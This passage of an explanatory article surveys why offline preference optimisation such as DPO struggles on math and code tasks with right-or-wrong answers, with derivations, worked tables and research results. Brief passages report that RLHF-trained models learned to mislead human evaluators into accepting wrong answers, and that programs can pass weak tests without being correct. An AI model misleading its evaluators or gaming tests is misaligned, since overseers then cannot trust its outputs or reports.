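# When Offline Preference Optimisation Fails: Sparse Correctness Tasks and Low-Diversity Preference Data

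## How preference pairs train a language model

Offline preference optimisation methods train a language model on a fixed collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as better. The model learns from these responses without generating new ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known of these methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involved training several models and sampling from one of them throughout. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find the right data and settings for DPO. After that, DPO spread quickly.

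Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on open-ended text, training models of up to 6 billion parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarise Reddit posts and answer single questions in a dialogue. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting. None of these tasks has a single right answer, whereas most math and code problems do. Feedback on a long solution to such a problem is called sparse because it often comes only at the end. Some preference datasets are narrow, with prompts from a few topics, responses from a few models or labels from a single judge. Both sparse feedback and narrow data can cause problems for DPO, for reasons that start with its loss function.

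### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product is tiny for any long response, so training uses its natural logarithm, measured in nats. An increase of 1 nat makes a response about 2.7 times as probable.

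Most training pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a set of good responses by raising the log-probability of every token in them. SFT includes no bad examples, so the model can't learn from it which mistakes to avoid. It also needs demonstrations, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one.

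A preference pair records such a judgement. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. To learn from many pairs at once, one needs a rule that connects these either-or choices to some underlying quality, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability

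$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that one can read the reward as an Elo score, the kind of rating that predicts the winner of a chess game. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

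### From a reward to the DPO loss

RLHF uses the pairs in two stages. It first fits a reward model, a network that predicts $r(x,y)$, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. Then it uses reinforcement learning to find a policy (the field's word for the model in training) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

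Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, so it measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this drift. Without the penalty, the policy could produce strange text that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

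DPO starts from the observation that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Putting both terms under one average turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log h(y)\big], \qquad h(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This would be a KL divergence if $h$ were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper distribution:

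$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$.

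Nobody can use the formula directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any reward function, then, corresponds to a log-ratio between its best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so on substitution the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two language models, both of which are easy to evaluate. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

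$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big].$$

Here $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability, in nats, that a response has gained relative to the reference model. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the chosen response's gain exceeds the rejected one's. Training no longer requires a separate reward model or sampling.

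Azar and colleagues restate the conditions under which DPO is equivalent to RLHF. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward is the true optimum of its own loss, the two methods have the same optimal policies. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show that with a finite dataset the DPO loss can have other minimisers, which favour responses that the dataset never compares.

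### One pair, worked through

The gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's parameters) shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big].$$

The reference model is frozen, so the bracketed difference can change only through the policy's own log-probabilities. Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with equal weight on each. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is near 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. It shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with a large margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

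Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 for any pair of responses and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 7, the gap is 10 nats. With the default $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1}) = 0.313$. The table shows three variations on this example.

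| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | $\beta$ | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +3 | −7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −3 | −13 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| +10 | −20 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| +3 | −7 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The row that begins with −3 has the same loss as the one above it, even though the chosen response has become less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap. The last row shows the effect of $\beta$. At 0.5, a gap of 10 nats brings the loss close to zero, and the updates nearly stop. At 0.1, the same gap still produces substantial updates that move the policy further from the reference model. Lambert writes that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one allows over-optimisation. The right value varies by task, and Rafailov and colleagues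 used 0.5 for summaries.

### Where the responses come from

The loss works on any preference pair, whoever wrote the responses. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and people label them. In practice, teams often reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model they have no access to. For dialogue, the first DPO experiments used 170,000 conversations with an assistant whose underlying model the researchers could not identify. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the model that wrote the responses.

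Responses sampled from the current model are on-policy data, while responses from another model, a person or an older version of the same model are off-policy. A dataset sampled from the model before training starts is on-policy at the first update and becomes more off-policy with each later one.

Training methods differ in how often they refresh the data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Offline training never refreshes that model ($s = \infty$), while online training refreshes it at every step ($s = 1$). Anything in between is semi-online, and their experiments include $s = 5$, 10 and 100. All of these can use the DPO loss, although "DPO" alone usually means the offline version.

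Online training more often uses one of two reinforcement learning algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling from the policy and making several passes of updates on those samples. PPO gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better the result was than expected. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the objective, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a narrow band in one round of updates, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. The expected result comes from a value model, a second network typically about as large as the policy.

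*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem are correct and earn 1, while the other 6 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of a correct attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

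The scores may come from a learned reward model or from a program that checks the response automatically. A score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. A response earns a fixed reward if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. For math, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and it must treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For code, it runs unit tests. Such checks are much harder to fool than a learned reward model, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a program can exploit weak test cases and pass without being correct.

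### What counts as failure

Verifiable tasks also make results easier to measure. The simplest measure is accuracy on one attempt, and another is pass@$k$, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time, independently on each try, has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Training can improve one measure without improving the other. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over $k$ samples but not pass@$k$, and inferred that training had made the model more reliable at producing correct answers it could already find, but had added little fundamental ability.

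Claims that offline preference training "fails" on such tasks can mean three different things, and each calls for its own comparison.

1. The model ends below its starting point. The comparison is with the checkpoint from just before preference training.
2. The model does no better than SFT would have made it. The fair comparison is a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, a baseline that Rafailov and colleagues included in their own tests. If it does as well, the rejected responses have contributed nothing.
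3. The model improves, but by less than online training would have improved it. This needs an online run from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts.

The same results can count as success or failure depending on which of these a writer has in mind. Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 47.4% of the problems in the benchmark Math500. Offline DPO raised that to 53.7%, and online DPO to 58.7%. Offline training therefore succeeded if the test is whether the model improved, and it achieved a little over half of the online gain. Their table of math results has no SFT run, so it doesn't show whether offline DPO would have beaten SFT on the same correct answers.

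## What happens when right and wrong answers are turned into preference pairs

A preference pair records which of two responses is better, but not how good either one is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only differences in reward matter, so two wrong answers to a math problem can have the same reward gap as two right ones. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preference labels, for example, include the verdict "neither response is valid" for cases where both answers are wrong. The DPO loss cannot represent that verdict, so whoever builds the training set must either drop the example or pick a winner.

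### Preferred answers and correct answers

When people choose the better of two responses, correctness is only one of their reasons. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different errors affect a response's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers marked responses for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false, while a separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5. Across 900 responses, refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

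The researchers then instructed models to sound either confident or hesitant, and checked a sample of the responses for factual errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was confident. They reported more errors in hesitant text than in ordinary responses, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but it's unclear which causes which. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where checking a fact takes effort and no single answer is right.

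Even on math questions, people do not always choose the right answer. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes from LMArena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They used two other language models to grade responses to math questions with a definite answer, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the graders agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one 74% of the time. Users' mistakes involved complex formulas and precise calculations, such as discount rates and taxes. In another 67%, both responses were right, but users chose one over the other 56% of the time.

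These shares imply about 800 votes for one correct answer over another and about 365 for a correct answer over a wrong one. More than half of the pairs in a dataset built from these votes would therefore compare two correct answers. A model could learn little from those pairs except which style of explanation people like.

Training on human approval can widen the gap between approval and correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, where a program could check the answers. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose more than correctness did, and evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers.

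The problem remains when a model replaces the human judge. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) found that a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 math and reasoning questions. One answer in each pair backtracked to reconsider an earlier step, and the other went straight to the result. Gemini preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

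A preference for brevity can reduce accuracy. Suppose a cautious method solves three problems out of three, while a direct method solves only the first two. A judge who likes brevity will prefer the direct answer on those two problems and the cautious one on the third. The direct method wins two of the three comparisons even though it is correct less often. A model that can't tell in advance which problems need caution would learn to be direct.

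Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from orderings, there is some measure of quality on which the trained model falls short of the best it could have been by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies it can choose from. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. But the theorem relies on fine differences in quality. Labellers can avoid the problem by declaring a tie unless one response is clearly better, which works when responses either succeed or fail. Checking only the final answer has the same effect, because all correct answers get the same score.

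Preferences can still help choose among answers that are equally correct. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranked each group of sampled answers by correctness first, and used a preference-trained model's score only to order answers with the same verdict. Online training with this ranking averaged 65.2% on medical questions, compared with 62.7% for ordinary GRPO.

### When the label is certain

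For math and code, dataset builders can leave the judge out. They sample several answers to a problem, check each one automatically, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. This makes the labels reliable, but it also makes them certain, and the Bradley-Terry model has trouble with certainty. Solving its formula for the reward gap gives

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the chosen response wins. In DPO the margin takes the place of the reward gap. The chosen response must therefore gain $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ more nats of log-probability than the rejected one.

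| Probability that the chosen response wins | Reward gap | Required gap in nats, $\beta = 0.1$ | Required gap in nats, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 69 | 13.8 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A gap of 46 nats multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about $10^{20}$. If a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, the gap must be infinite. Azar and colleagues showed that the KL penalty then no longer restrains the model. Raising $\beta$ shrinks every finite gap in the table, but an infinite gap divided by $\beta$ is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability at any setting of $\beta$.

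This gap is infinite because the answers were turned into pairs. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has a gap of only 10 nats, which is the 22,000-fold change in odds from the earlier example. A pair records which answer is better but not the size of the reward difference. The Bradley-Terry model estimates that size from how often the better answer wins, and if it always wins, the estimated difference is infinite.

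Subjective data can have the same problem. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a pair with only one label can't show any disagreement. Disagreement between judges about similar pairs can still limit the margin in subjective data, but a reliable answer checker provides no such disagreement.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected by this infinite optimum because its reward model underfits. In practice, regularisation keeps the learned rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it. DPO's updates also weaken as the gap grows. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 46 nats, the gradient weight is 0.01. Training therefore moves towards the infinite optimum, but a finite run may stop far short of it.

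### A finite target for the margin

The alternative that Azar and colleagues proposed, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. Apart from a constant factor, its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is again the log-probability gained relative to the reference model and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats. A pair with a gap of 3 nats still pushes the responses apart, while a pair with a gap of 10 pulls them back together. DPO would push them apart in both cases.

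IPO's loss comes from changing what the policy maximises. RLHF and DPO maximise the average of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, minus the KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to another. The log term has no upper limit, and it rises more between 0.99 and 0.999 than between 0.5 and 0.9. IPO replaces the log term with $p$, which can't exceed 1.

Suppose a reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and the first always beats the second. Compared with an answer drawn at random from the same two, the first wins three quarters of the time (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and the second wins one quarter. The best policy under IPO chooses the first answer with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 99% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 62% at $\tau = 1$. Under DPO, the probability is 100% at any $\beta$.

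Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference only in toy problems with three or four possible answers, and did not train a language model. IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while the rejected one's probability falls further.

### Future Policy Approximation

Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, applied the argument about certain labels to math. A correct and an incorrect solution often share many steps. If training drives the incorrect solution's probability towards zero, it can also suppress tokens that correct solutions need.

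Their remedy drops the pairwise loss. Each solution gets a reward $R$ of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, and training maximises the average of

$$R \times \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The exponent, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, turns the solution's probability into an average probability per token (a geometric mean), so long solutions don't automatically count for less. The size of each update is proportional to this average, so a wrong solution that is already improbable produces only a small update.

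The trouble is that this brake works only after the probability has fallen, by which time the shared tokens may have suffered too. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) applies the brake earlier by weighting each update with a forecast of the probability. The forecast starts from the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. It takes the change in logits since the reference model and extends it by a factor $\lambda$:

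$$\text{forecast logits} = \text{current logits} + \lambda\,(\text{current logits} - \text{reference logits}).$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has lowered the probability of one from 50% to 40%. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast is 23%. If the token belongs to a wrong solution, the lower forecast weakens the updates against that solution before the token's probability has dropped that far.

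Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and discarded the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. They then compared training methods by average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on correct solutions | DPO | ±1 rewards without the forecast | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 40.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
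| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

FPA did best on all three models. In code generation, it beat DPO by a little over 1 point on average on both models tested. On Math500, it reached 73% in about three hours, including data generation, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, needed about 17 hours on the same hardware.

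DPO's results vary a good deal between models. It improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 9 points and clearly beat SFT, so DPO can work even when the labels are certain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it matched SFT, and it left the Llama model's performance unchanged.

The experiments don't establish that the infinite margin caused DPO's shortfall. The objective with ±1 rewards also has its optimum where wrong solutions have zero probability, and it has no KL penalty. Without the forecast, it did worse than DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, and its accuracy fell sharply in long runs. Adding a KL penalty raised its average on that model from 46.3% to 48.4%, still well below FPA's 51.8%. The timing of the updates against wrong solutions seems to matter more here than whether the optimum is finite. The experiments didn't include IPO, so they don't show how much a finite target would have helped.

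### Problems that yield no pair

The problems that Oh and colleagues discarded point to another cost of using pairs. A pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer, and a small sample may not contain both. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then $N$ independent samples are all correct with probability $p^N$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of getting at least one pair is therefore

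$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate $p$ | 5 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 15% | 73% |

The method works best on problems of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a training method that varies with problem difficulty, defines medium difficulty as the range where at least 80% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. With eight samples per group, that means success rates between about 18% and 82%.

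Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. At a success rate of 2%, 35 samples give an even chance of getting a pair, but at 0.1% it takes almost 700. Even when pairs do appear, the same correct answer may be used in many of them. With 64 samples and a success rate of 2%, the expected number of correct answers is 1.3, so a single correct answer may have to be paired with dozens of wrong ones. Hard problems, where the model has most to learn, therefore drop out of the dataset or enter it with very few correct answers.

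The usual substitute for a correct answer from the model is a reference solution from another source, such as a textbook author or a stronger model. The same arrangement is common outside math. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of 5,386 pairs. A reference solution guarantees a pair whenever the model gets a problem wrong, but the two responses then differ in source as well as correctness, so the model can reduce its loss by favouring the reference solution's notation, level of detail or tone.

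The chosen response is also off-policy and may be very improbable under the model. Consider a 300-token textbook solution to which the model assigns a log-probability of −300 nats. If training raises this by 46 nats and leaves the rejected answer's log-probability unchanged, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ already corresponds to a 99% preference. At −254 nats, however, the model will still practically never write that solution, so any benefit has to come from similar solutions that become more probable along with it. The preliminary fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues recommend reduces this mismatch but doesn't guarantee that the model can solve the problem.

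Oh and colleagues have some evidence that it matters who wrote the preference pairs. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.2% after DPO on a public dataset of math pairs, compared with 47.9% after DPO on pairs it had written itself. The researchers attribute part of the difference to authorship, but the public pairs also compare single steps rather than whole solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

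### Why online training doesn't escape, and what it adds

Offline training gets no preference pair when the sampled answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, and GRPO likewise learns nothing from such a group. The formula above therefore also gives the chance that a group of $N$ answers produces a GRPO update. According to *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of GRPO groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training.

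The resemblance goes further. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO is itself a form of preference optimisation over groups, as *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form of the update. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update for that prompt, before any clipping or KL penalty, is

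$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for the correct and incorrect answers. Like DPO's, this update raises one side and lowers the other. The factor in front is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.33 when one in eight is. Rare successes also make the update noisy, because $\bar{s}_+$ may rest on a single answer, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out. Sparse success alone therefore can't explain why offline training would do worse than online training.

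Groups in which every answer is wrong can also be useful for training. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested variants that give more weight to problems with low success rates and penalise wrong answers even when the whole group is wrong. On arithmetic puzzles, starting from a model that solved 2.5% of them, two variants reached about 80%, while GRPO levelled off at about 74%. The variants made no notable difference when training started from models that already solved 30% to 40% of their problems. Offline methods that score each answer separately could also use all-wrong groups, but methods that need a correct answer in every pair can't.

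Online sampling also gives the model new chances to produce a pair as it improves. Heckel and colleagues sampled 16 answers per puzzle. If every puzzle had the starting success rate of 2.5%, about a third of the groups of 16 would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them at a success rate of 50%. Difficulty actually varied, and many hard puzzles remained late in training, but the model tried them again each time they came up. An offline dataset collected at the start would have permanently excluded most of the puzzles, and would have kept pairs for others that the model later solved every time.

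Collecting the pairs again from the updated model recovers some of this advantage without sampling at every step. For example, if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of getting a pair from 64 samples rises from 6% to 73%. Lanchantin and colleagues note that earlier studies got much stronger results by collecting pairs again than from standard offline DPO. But if the model fails every problem in the set, neither this method nor sampling at every step can get started, because fresh samples contain no more correct answers than old ones.

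## Why the probability of correct answers can fall during training

Training with DPO can make correct answers less likely even when the dataset contains one for every problem. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the change in the chosen response's log-probability and the change in the rejected response's. The loss is therefore the same if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 12, or if the chosen one's rises by 3 nats and the rejected one's falls by 7. In the first case, the chosen response's probability falls by a factor of about 7, while in the second it rises by a factor of about 20.

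Several groups noticed such falls in early 2024, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues named them likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose between them must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

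Displacement can happen because a language model uses the same weights for the chosen and rejected responses, so pushing the rejected one down also moves the chosen one. DPO pushes the chosen response up as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. If the model kept a separate score for every response, an update on one pair would raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's, which would always make the chosen response more probable.

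### Near-identical solutions

Two solutions may be identical except that the preferred one contains "3 × 4 = 12" and the rejected one contains "3 × 4 = 14". Before the differing number, both solutions have the same tokens in the same context, so their log-probabilities cancel in the DPO loss and contribute nothing to the gradient. At that number, DPO raises the probability of 12 and lowers the probability of 14. After it, DPO raises the probability of each shared token in the context that contains 12 and lowers the probability of the same token in the context that contains 14.

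These later pushes can make the correct solution less likely. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's current probability, so a token that is already likely gets only a weak push. If the next word has a probability of 95% after the right number and 80% after the wrong one, the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20. The model represents the two contexts in nearly the same way, so both pushes act on nearly the same score, and the net effect is to make the shared word less likely in the correct solution too.

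*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) suggests that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) also attributes it to shared tokens and patterns, which lower the chosen response's probability once the rejected one has become very unlikely.

### One-token responses and the CHES score

Overlapping text can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with single-token responses. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

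| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
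| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the displaced probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen one. The results were similar without the SFT round. They were also similar with IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, so such a target doesn't prevent displacement.

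A model turns the text so far into a hidden vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO update moves the hidden vector along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected token's. Suppose each token's vector were a single number for agreement: −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector by $-2-(-3) = +1$, so the score of "Never" changes by −3, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The loss improves because the score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both, so the probability of "No" can fall.

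Razin and colleagues proved a result of the same form for real token vectors, which have far more coordinates and also change during training. The chosen token's probability tends to fall more when its vector points the same way as the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens' vectors point along the difference between the two.

For longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter as well. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

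$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses, the groups with higher scores had larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, in perfect order. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance didn't predict displacement in the same test. But that doesn't clear near-identical math solutions, because even the closest pairs in a chat dataset may differ a good deal.

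Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can make models refuse fewer unsafe requests even when they are being trained to refuse them. They trained each model on pairs of its own responses, always preferring a refusal to a response that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one of two similar responses had moved probability to their opposite.

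### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the fall by what happens when training pushes down a response that was already unlikely. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent changes the score of every token $i$ in that position by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i = l]),$$

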